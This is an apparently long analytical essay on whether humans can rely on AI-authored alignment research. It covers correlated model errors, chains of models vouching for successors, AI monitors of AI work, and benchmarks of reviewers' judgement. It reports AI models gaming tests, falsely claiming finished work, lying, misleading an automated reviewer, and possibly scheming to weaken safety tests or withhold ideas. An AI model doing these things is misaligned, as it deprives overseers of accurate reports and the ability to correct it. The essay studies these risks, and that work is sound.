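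### How errors could escape without scheming

The forum discussion was about one proposal and one reviewer, whereas Bowkis and colleagues consider the whole research programme described earlier, in which AI agents help to assess their successors. They assume that the first agents are not scheming. They worry that the research will look compelling but contain important errors that nobody spots, so that the developer wrongly concludes that its next system is safe. They set aside the case where people and agents find no way to align the next system, because the developer would then at least know it had failed.

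In the early stages, people would set the research directions and make most of the important judgements, such as whether a better score reflects better alignment. But agents would already be making some judgements themselves. If a developer asks agents to provoke a model into misbehaving, the agents have to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Later, agents would invent research methods and measures and write more of the overall safety assessment themselves. People would then be like a funding body reading reports from the projects it has paid for.

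Human researchers would also make mistakes on the fuzzy tasks in such a programme. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find.

The first is selection against the reviewer. They think that AI research is under more pressure than human research to win human approval, and that the remaining errors may become harder to spot as training continues.

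Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. An agent that builds a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Anyone who noticed the name could change it in seconds. Other leaks would be harder to see, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues that a human reviewer wouldn't check for. A reviewer who knows that an agent built the test can look for such mistakes, as well as lower her confidence in it.

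Solutions for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that a model has learned from vast amounts of data. This seems a weaker reason to care about the author, because a reviewer who judges on content alone would also have to withhold approval from an argument she didn't understand, unless she had some other way to check it.

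Agents can also produce far more research than people, so there will be more errors in total, and reviewers may have to hurry. When a safety assessment draws on thousands of results, there are more ways for those results to depend on each other without anyone noticing. This problem is worse when the researchers are copies of one agent, because they share weights, training and data and so are more likely than a group of people to make the same mistakes.

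A mistake can spread further when agents also choose what to measure. At present, people generally define the measures and agents try to improve the scores. If an agent designed a measure of honesty with a subtle flaw, every later project that optimised for that measure would inherit the flaw. A reviewer who checked only whether the scores had gone up would miss it.

### Ten papers with one assumption

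Even if every study is correct, a developer may draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each giving some evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But all ten may assume the same theory of how agents behave, such as the persona selection model. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may fail at once.

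Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 50 per cent before anyone reads the papers. A study of a system that isn't scheming always gives a reassuring result, and a study of one that is scheming does so half the time. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results bring the chance of scheming down to

1 ÷ (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case the studies would look reassuring whatever the system was like. A scheming system would then pass all ten with probability 0.9 ÷ 2¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the chance of scheming after the results is

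0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9 per cent

This is about ninety times the first figure. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the case where none of the papers is informative.

Someone who read the ten papers one at a time could be right to approve each of them. If the assumption appears in all ten, a reader who compares them may notice it from the content alone. An unwritten assumption or habit is the greater danger. In that case, learning that copies of one model wrote all ten papers gives the reader a reason to count them as fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

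The agents are only one source of such dependence. Human reviewers share biases, and researchers who use the same methods and concepts may make the same mistakes. Some connections are hard to find by comparing papers in pairs, because they may show up only across a larger group. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned gradient hacking (influencing its own training), every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

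A developer might try to avoid the problem by having an agent pick a few key papers for people to read closely. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Engineers who make safety cases for other technologies sometimes use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how uncertain claims depend on each other. These could help people account for the connections they know about.

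People have made this kind of mistake without AI. A commenter on a summary of the paper recalled how analysts priced bundles of loans before the 2008 crisis. The analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. The mathematics was straightforward and each model was correct given its assumptions, but the combined position was catastrophically wrong when prices fell. The commenter doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question how the problem was framed.

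### How models report on their own work

There is already evidence that models overstate what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues point to convincing but false mathematical proofs, incomplete work that models present as better than it is, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. Anthropic reported that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples.

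The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also come from an extreme setting, in which the task has no honest solution and anyone who knows this can recognise a claim of success as false. They therefore don't measure how often a model misreports ordinary research, or how often a reviewer would believe the false report. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

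Still, the figures bear on how to read an agent's account of its work. When an agent reports that an experiment ran as planned, a reader who can't inspect the run has to rely on the agent's word. The rate at which similar models make false reports is then relevant evidence that the report itself doesn't contain. Alignment researchers will also sometimes unknowingly set an impossible task, and the most useful thing an agent can do then is say that it failed.

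### Training agents to judge better

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, since a developer can't count on finding mistakes safely afterwards. More human ratings wouldn't be enough, because people's approval is unreliable on these tasks. The paper discusses two other approaches.

One approach is to train agents on a related task that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might teach it what drives a model's behaviour. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will have learned to predict the results of flawed tests. Someone would still need to judge the agent's experiments to find out whether the skill had carried over,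 and judging them was the original problem. A good enough theory of how training generalises could make this unnecessary, but researchers don't yet have one.

The other approach is scalable oversight, which tries to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim, and a person may only have to settle the one point that decides the dispute. Participants in the discussion of Leike's post also hoped that an opponent could point out how the reviewer was being fooled, though they weren't sure how long this would work before the systems learned to exploit it.

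Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model says about another. Dividing the problem can still help, as long as the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. The second obstacle is combining the answers. Debate was designed for claims that follow logically from their parts, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the example of the ten papers, a person could answer every smaller question correctly and still arrive at 0.1 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

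### How much to discount

A sceptical reader of the summary thought the paper overemphasised the risk of false confidence. People who delegate work usually take into account that they trust the other party less than themselves. In the reader's view, researchers would notice that much AI research was poor, even if they couldn't tell which parts, and would change their minds less because of it. Millions of AI-generated papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would, and most of the harm would be lost productivity.

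In this reply, origin still counts as evidence, since the readers it describes trust the papers less because AI systems wrote them. It also plausibly describes careful readers. But discounting each paper may not be enough. Suppose a cautious reader lets each reassuring paper multiply the odds of safety by only 1.1, instead of the 2 in the earlier calculation. If she treats 100 papers as independent, she'll still multiply the odds by about 14,000. To avoid this, she has to limit the total confidence she takes from one source's papers.

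In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant argued that the problem of selection arises only if developers train a model by rewarding research that people approve of. A model that learned to imitate existing alignment research would write what human researchers write, with the same sorts of mistakes, so reviewers would be no worse off than they are now. The participant thought such a model could still greatly speed up research, although it might turn out to have aims of its own.

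A reader who knew only that "an AI wrote it" would miss this difference between two ways of producing an AI author. The difference is also easily lost. If a laboratory takes 100 drafts from an imitator and keeps the one its reviewers like best, or trains the next model on the drafts that people approved, it brings back the selection that imitation had avoided. Imitation also gives no assurance about arguments that go beyond anything human researchers have written, and aligning a superintelligence may require such arguments.

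Human research shares many of the faults on the list. People write to win approval from referees and funders, select their best results, and follow the fashions of their field, so ten papers by ten people may also rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors. They give reasons to expect more of them in AI research but don't measure the difference, and they say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than comparable human work. If a human team had spent years learning what one funding panel likes, the panel would have reason to apply the 44 per cent row of the table to that team's proposals too.

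## The view that an author who may be under assessment must be trusted first

A reviewer who discounts a proposal because of its origin needs to know roughly how often its author is wrong. She can usually estimate this from the author's earlier work, if somebody has checked it. This is harder when people will use the proposal to help decide whether its author is safe, because they are still trying to establish how reliable the author is.

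An aligned AI system might argue for dropping a safety test it is about to take because the test is uninformative. A scheming system would have a reason to make the same argument even if the test were good, and might make it just as persuasively. If both would write much the same text, readers can't tell from it which kind of system wrote it. A scheming system could also deliberately weaken safety research that people had asked it to do.

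People who hold this view therefore want evidence about the author from outside the proposal before they rely on the proposal. They might look at how the author behaves on tasks that people can check, or study the author's internal workings.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes that developers defer to AI advisers on questions that people can't answer well themselves, such as whether to deploy a model. The proposal explicitly depends on the advisers not being "egregiously misaligned" at the start or becoming so as their research grows more complex. They would have to mostly try to do their job, as most human employees do. Training in good reasoning wouldn't guarantee this, since an adviser that wanted only approval could appear to seek the truth for as long as that pleased people. Developers would need other research to rule out this possibility.

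The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can trust results they have no time to reproduce because they can hold one another responsible. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible, so on her account people can at most rely on one, rather than trust it, and they need evidence that it is reliable before they do.

### How close the author is to the subject

How much this matters depends on which system the proposal concerns.

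| The proposal concerns | Interest the author might have | Errors they might share |
|---|---|---|
| The author itself | Keeping its present aims, or avoiding a test it would fail | All of the author's own |
| The author's successor | Passing on its aims, or delaying its replacement | Those the successor learns from the author's data or judgements |
| A stronger model of the same family | Favouring a relative | Those that come from common training data and methods |
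| An unrelated model | Little beyond a good score | Those common to most current models |

The interests are conjectures, because they assume that the author has aims beyond its task, which may be false of any particular model. Shared errors require no aims at all. Suppose a developer asks a model that habitually sounds too certain to design a test for overconfidence. The model may accept overconfident answers as normal, so its test may fail to detect its own overconfidence. If it also writes training data for its successor, it may pass the fault on.

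A scheming AI author would not automatically benefit from a misaligned successor, because the successor's aims might differ from its own. Carlsmith notes that AI systems that escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. An author with hidden aims might therefore do excellent research on how to control a successor and disagree with people only about who should control it. The quality of the research would then be weak evidence about the author's aims.

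A stronger relative isn't necessarily a successor, since a company can develop several lines of models at once. The difference in ability is a further problem because a weaker author may fail to look for behaviour that it couldn't produce itself.

An author's relation to the subject can also change after the proposal is written. Claude had no obvious stake in other developers' small models, but Anthropic then tried one of the resulting methods on one of its own production models, so the subject became a model related to Claude. A laboratory that recorded the relation only when the proposal arrived would miss this change.

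### Outputs that people cannot check

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay supports judging arguments by their content, but he is also the best-known pessimist about doing so with advanced AI. The two positions are compatible because he had said that an argument replaces authority only for listeners who can follow it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he argues that people will not be able to follow the outputs that matter most.

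Yudkowsky's argument concerns a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophically dangerous AI system. If people already knew how to carry one out, they could do it now, so an AI system would help only by working out something they don't know. But without that knowledge, people can't predict everything the system's plan would cause. A system whose plans they could fully follow would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no AI output that people can check before using it could save the world.

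He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they don't know. An author that understands its situation could also choose its outputs to mislead people, including about how capable it is.

One step in this argument is too quick, because people can often check something they couldn't find themselves, as mathematicians did with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances. Someone in the thirteenth century could also switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. Yudkowsky would answer that a plan's effects depend on a world that people only partly understand, and that trying the plan may be fatal. So his argument is strongest for plans that nobody can safely try on a small scale. It is much weaker for a proof,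 or for the rebuttal method described earlier, which someone can test on a small model in an afternoon.

The disagreement is then about whether many small, checkable results could add up to a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks outputs weak enough to check are too weak to help. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks AI systems could do a lot of experimental work on the methods people use to evaluate the rest of the research, such as ways of detecting scheming.

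Yudkowsky also doubts that having one AI system check another would solve the problem, because sufficiently advanced systems might cooperate with each other at people's expense. His example involves systems that can verify each other's commitments, which he says excludes human-level systems. The argument is therefore a reason to worry more about the later stages of an automated research programme than about the reviewers that laboratories use today.

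### A client who cannot judge the expert

Wentworth's objection, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), starts with a comedy sketch. A client asks an engineer for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The engineer tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client doesn't understand. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI system will be in the client's position. They won't know what to ask for, and the AI may succeed by giving them something that only looks right.

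A well-meaning expert could also fail such a client. In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague examines its internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their manager decides to trust the answer, even though it isn't a prediction about what the action would do.

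The people in this example established something about the author before relying on it, and still went wrong. The argument is therefore about the client's ignorance, and would apply equally whether the expert was a human contractor or an AI system with no stake in the result. A reviewer can be confident that an author is honest and still misunderstand what it told her.

Wentworth expects at least 30 per cent of the people who want to outsource alignment to notice this mistake, but he expects subtler versions to be the usual outcome. A client also needs some expertise to choose an expert, or to reward the right behaviour when training a model, and can't learn from a failure they don't notice.

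Wentworth considers better interfaces as a partial remedy. He repeats a story about an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent, and in alignment that takes the same missing expertise. He mainly advises people to learn more about alignment themselves. Partial knowledge helps, because a manager who had thought about faults other than deception would be more likely to question the answer.

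This expertise is scarce even among specialists. Leike told AXRP that alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and that experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that it neglects the main hope of people who favour outsourcing, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. A developer could train an AI system to explain its answers as usefully as possible to its audience. The reviewer warned that training on questions people can judge may not carry over to alignment, and that a reckless company might ask its own AI system for advice and follow the reckless plan it receives. The reviewer still thought a cautious developer could benefit if it moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

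### Each model vouching for the next

If people could establish that one AI system is trustworthy, they could ask it to assess a more capable system, then ask that system to assess the next. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes starting this process as a chicken-and-egg problem, because people need an aligned system to help them find out how to align systems. The usual answer is bootstrapping, which means starting with a modest alignment method that is good enough for the first researcher and improving it from there.

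In such a chain, everything rests on the first model. Suppose people are 90 per cent confident that it is trustworthy. Each trustworthy model then has a 98 per cent chance of producing and approving a trustworthy successor, while an untrustworthy one only ever leads to more untrustworthy ones. The chance that the tenth model is trustworthy is

0.9 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.75

Even if every later step were perfect, this chance could not exceed 0.9. A long series of approvals would add nothing to what people knew about the first model, though it might look like growing evidence.

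The limit applies only if each model's word is the sole evidence about the next. Suppose people also test every generation themselves, and each test exposes an untrustworthy model 30 per cent of the time. A line of ten untrustworthy models would pass all the tests with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

Quite weak tests could therefore raise confidence well above its starting point, provided they don't all miss the same fault. They might all miss a model's habit of behaving well when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But Apollo saw so many remarks from the model about being tested that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

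An honest first model would not be enough either. Bowkis and colleagues want the overall safety assessment to be calibrated as well as to show low risk. Calibrated means that among many systems given a 2 per cent chance of scheming, about 2 per cent would be scheming. An honest model could still give a figure for its successor that is far too low, and people would then trust the successor too much from the start of its work.

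Leike's answer is to keep each step small. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he thought the plan was pretty likely to work. He argued that people only have to align the next generation of models, with help from the current one, which is substantially easier than aligning a superintelligence themselves. An assessor nearly as capable as the model it assesses should miss less than a person would.

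This depends on how smoothly abilities grow. Yudkowsky expects a fast gain in abilities to break many of the assumptions behind earlier alignment work at about the same time. He cites human evolution as a precedent, since people's behaviour served reproduction fairly well for tens of thousands of years, until a burst of technology that included contraception. If he is right, many successful small steps would be poor evidence that a large one would succeed.

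Leike addresses part of this in *Alignment is not solved*. He writes that it wasn't obvious in advance whether developers could keep models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and that some early results were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He now thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable". This example supports proceeding in small steps to the extent that people noticed these faults while the models were still too weak to do more than limited damage. It is weaker evidence that small steps would catch faults a more capable model could hide.

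### Claude as author, judge and subject

Laboratories already use closely related models to write alignment work, judge it and serve as its subjects. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus version was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure. It had received some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process.

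Sonnet 5 could write data but couldn't propose new training methods. It had to reduce ten kinds of failure at once, including deception and sycophancy. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt with Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the responses. They rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it show more awareness of being tested.

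In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65 per cent of the measured safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, whereas the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

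So a model can improve a slightly stronger related model, at least on the failures an audit measures. But Sonnet 5 was searching for data that scored well on this kind of audit, so its best result may overstate its success. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only ten failures and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole. They also did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

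The choice of judge matters too. In the general description of the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both stages the conversations and rates them. If it did so in this experiment, the author, judge and subject were all Claude models, and a fault that all Claude models treat as normal could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

Claude models also checked the main experiments, in which Opus 4.8 devised the methods, for rule-breaking. Before each training run, another instance of Opus 4.8 read the code and decided whether it followed the rules. Afterwards, Sonnet 5 read the records of the work, including the author's written reasoning, and rated them for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every record that looked suspicious.

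They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). Most often, the author had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer, and none of those methods reached the top three for its problem.

Opus 4.8 therefore reported misconduct by other copies of itself, which counts against the simplest fear, that a model will always hide misconduct by related models. But the 39 cases are only those the monitors caught. Estimating how many they missed would require records in which people had independently identified the cheating. Chen and colleagues also say that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to escape detection, so the result is weak evidence about an author that is trying hard to escape it.

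Anthropic has also used Claude to measure Claude's part in its research. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If the models applied the wrong standard for what counts as leading a project, the figure could be too high or too low. That error would matter for safety because the figure indicates how much of the work still depends on human judgement.

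### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A laboratory could have another company's model judge the work, but this helps only if the two models miss different flaws. Suppose the author overlooks a fifth of the flaws in its own work. If the judge independently misses a fifth of all flaws, both will miss only 4 in 100. If the judge instead misses three-quarters of the flaws the author overlooked, both will miss 15 in 100.

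Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even between models from different companies.

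In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge from another company may therefore still favour an author that makes the same mistakes.

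Both studies relied largely on questions with known answers, which made it possible to count shared errors. We can't count shared errors in the same way for fuzzy research judgements, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. The models tested were also older than those now doing alignment research. Still, the findings make it unsafe to assume that models from two different developers make errors independently.

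The AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiments also often came up with similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, which the AI researchers had all read. People may converge for the same reason. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method shared a basic approach, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. So agreement between a person and an AI system may also be weaker evidence than it seems.

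### Poor evaluation without scheming

The demand for trust combines two worries that Carlsmith treats separately. People may fail to get good alignment research from a capable AI system because it is scheming, or because they can't evaluate its work even if it isn't working against them.

Carlsmith thinks that if the AI isn't scheming, people can learn a great deal by studying its behaviour. They can observe how it performs on tasks they can judge, then investigate how that performance carries over to tasks they judge less well. Similar difficulties arise when companies automate other sciences, so many people will have a commercial reason to solve them. He grants that the commercial solutions might come too late, and that alignment, more than other sciences, includes questions people can settle only by thinking about them.

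Scheming would undermine much of this. A scheming system might do good work in other fields and poor work in alignment, so success elsewhere would be less reassuring. It might also withhold good ideas, and even a reviewer who judged every submission perfectly would not know what was missing. Carlsmith sees three possible ways forward: scheming may not arise in the systems people want to use, people may detect and prevent it, or they may get safe and useful research even from a system that schemes. He finds the last "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong methods for judging the research itself.

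On this analysis, people can sometimes use an author's work without trusting the author first. They most need that trust when they can't rule out scheming and can't check the proposal by experiment or proof. If the author is honest but fallible, evaluating its work still involves the usual difficulties, and a track record can help with them.

A critic of the essay on AI advisers objected that not every AI system is either trustworthy or scheming. A system might have no settled aims, or aims that shift with its surroundings. The essay's author replied that people have these failings too, and that human institutions often correct them over time. The critic answered that people have long experience of how other people change, such as when a lawyer becomes a monk. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems, so a system that behaves well now may be harder to predict than a person who does.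 This is a good reason to keep testing an AI author that has already earned some trust.

### Using work from an author nobody trusts

Participants in the same discussion distinguished between using AI systems to speed up research and deferring to them. A system that can carry out week-long programming tasks but has no interesting ideas could save researchers a lot of time. The researchers would still decide what the results meant, so they wouldn't have to trust the system's judgement about alignment.

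Chen and colleagues designed their experiments partly on this basis. The AI researchers submitted trained models, and a separate program scored them. One set of test data was stored under a different user account, in files the AI researchers had no permission to read, so its secrecy didn't depend on their good behaviour. The AI researchers also wrote each mini-paper before seeing results, so they couldn't invent a different rationale afterwards. These precautions would be useful with a human author too.

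A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that if an AI system names an important idea that a paper lacks, a person can usually check. If the system says that nothing is missing, she can't confirm this without searching for everything it might have overlooked. An untrusted author can therefore be a useful critic, even of safety tests for its own model family, because others can inspect the specific faults it reports, but its reassurances are worth much less.

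Measurement cannot always replace trust. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after days of work, which makes each trial slow and expensive. A laboratory that distrusted an author could still run the author's rebuttal method on a small model and measure how often the model gave in. But it would have much less reason to accept the author's opinion that the result made a stronger model safe to release.

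## Can reviewers tell good alignment proposals from bad by reading them?

A reviewer who judges proposals on content alone depends entirely on her ability to tell good ones from bad by reading them. Several groups have measured this ability in researchers and AI models, mostly with proposals that nobody had yet carried out.

### How often safety researchers agree

The closest test in alignment research is TASTE, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals for each research question. With some human guidance, it then narrowed them to three for each of 45 questions, favouring those that resembled proposals by human researchers.

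Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the resulting 135 proposals and said how confident they were. Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, with about 18 minutes per set, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, whom she hadn't talked to.

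Before the discussions, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals agreed 53 per cent of the time. If each had tossed a coin, they would have agreed 50 per cent of the time.

That doesn't quite mean the researchers were guessing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

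agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 53 per cent would then mean that each researcher was right about 62 per cent of the time. The true figure could be lower, because researchers who share a blind spot can agree and both be wrong.

After the discussions, agreement on strongly held preferences was 68 per cent, which would put p at 80 per cent. But agreement with the other pair across all levels of confidence was 49 per cent, slightly lower than before. Agreement on strongly held preferences was already 59 per cent before the discussions, so talking may mainly have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence. Even this is uncertain, because the figures for strong preferences come from fewer than 80 comparisons each.

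Baig and colleagues built the final benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept pairs in which one researcher held strong views after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time. Dropping different pairs to enforce the limit of ten gave estimates between 70 and 82 per cent. The estimate also depends on few people, since three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferred answers.

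AI models did worse. The best of 19, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Some models changed their choice when they saw the same two proposals in the opposite order. Many also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been told to focus on the quality of the idea. When shown the question, Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 69 per cent of pairs written for different questions but only 31 per cent of pairs written for the same question.

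The causes of human disagreement are more informative than the rates. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, someone had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would fix. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21 per cent, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Rereading the proposal would settle few disagreements of the last two kinds, because they are about things the text doesn't contain.

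### Agreement is not success

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers preferred the ones that would have worked. A model that scored 100 per cent would have learned to predict these researchers' judgments, including any mistakes they share.

TASTE also can't show whether authorship matters, because Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues compared AI proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. Raters choosing at random would have produced the same results even if one kind had been much better. The raters had no discussion stage in this exercise and didn't record their confidence, and Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

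In a small real-world test in December 2025, they also entered two AI proposals, picked from 40, in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The selectors didn't know that an AI system had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74. So an AI proposal can reach the middle of a serious field without arousing suspicion, but two hand-picked proposals can't show how often this would happen, or whether the one in the middle deserved its place.

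### Finding flaws in a research plan

Noticing that a proposal can't work is easier than ranking two reasonable ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the easier skill by asking whether a reader could tell, before seeing any results, if a planned experiment could test its hypothesis.

They began with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. They kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness and had scored it either high or low. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. The final set has 1,099 plans, 641 sound and 458 unsound according to the reviewers' scores.

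Twelve AI models judged the plans under two sets of instructions. The standard instructions were to give a structured assessment, and the strict ones were to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong. Because the conference reviewers had seen full papers, Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw. Going by the percentages they report, these researchers approved 69 of the 119 plans that the conference reviewers had rated sound, and 17 of the 208 rated unsound.

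| Reader | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Unsound share of approvals, if half of all plans are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, standard instructions | 92% | 74% | 45% |
| Models, strict instructions | 36% | 20% | 35% |
| Researchers (327 plans) | 58% | 8% | 12% |

Under standard instructions, the models approved nearly every plan, so their approval was weak evidence that a plan was sound. Strict instructions mostly made them reject more of both sound and unsound plans. GPT-5.4 went from approving about three-quarters of the sound plans to approving none. An agent that consulted the research literature still approved two-thirds of the unsound plans at its most demanding setting.

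The models could detect some flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, have successors, so the exact rates may be out of date.

The human figures support the content-only view more than anything in TASTE does. People who read only a plan usually rejected the ones that reviewers of the full paper had found unsound, although they also rejected 42 per cent of the sound ones. But their task was easier, because the benchmark excludes middling papers, while earlier rounds of selection had probably removed many of the obviously bad proposals from TASTE. The standard is still the opinion of other researchers, and the plans come from machine learning in general.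 Whether an experiment has a suitable baseline is a more clear-cut question than whether we could learn anything about a future system from its result.

### Whether a good rating predicts a good result

To find out whether reviewers prefer ideas that work, someone has to carry them out. A group at Stanford University did this in two stages. In the first, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) had 49 researchers each write an idea for improving language models through better prompts. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long outdated, produced ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small check, experts identified the AI ideas no better than chance.

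Seventy-nine researchers rated the ideas without knowing their source. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. Most of the people who wrote the human ideas had thought of them on the spot, so the ideas may not have been their best.

Reviewers disagreed a good deal here too. Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked those picks against the other half's scores. The two halves agreed 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The same measure gives 66 per cent for completed papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference, and 72 per cent for papers about language models at ICLR. Reviewers evidently agree more easily once there are results to read.

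*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the second stage, in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without being told whether a person or the AI agent had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI agent 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could change experimental details but not the core method. Other experts then rated the resulting papers and code, also without knowing the source of each idea.

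| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure used in both stages. The AI ideas' final scores were also slightly lower, but with each idea counted once, that difference could easily be due to chance.

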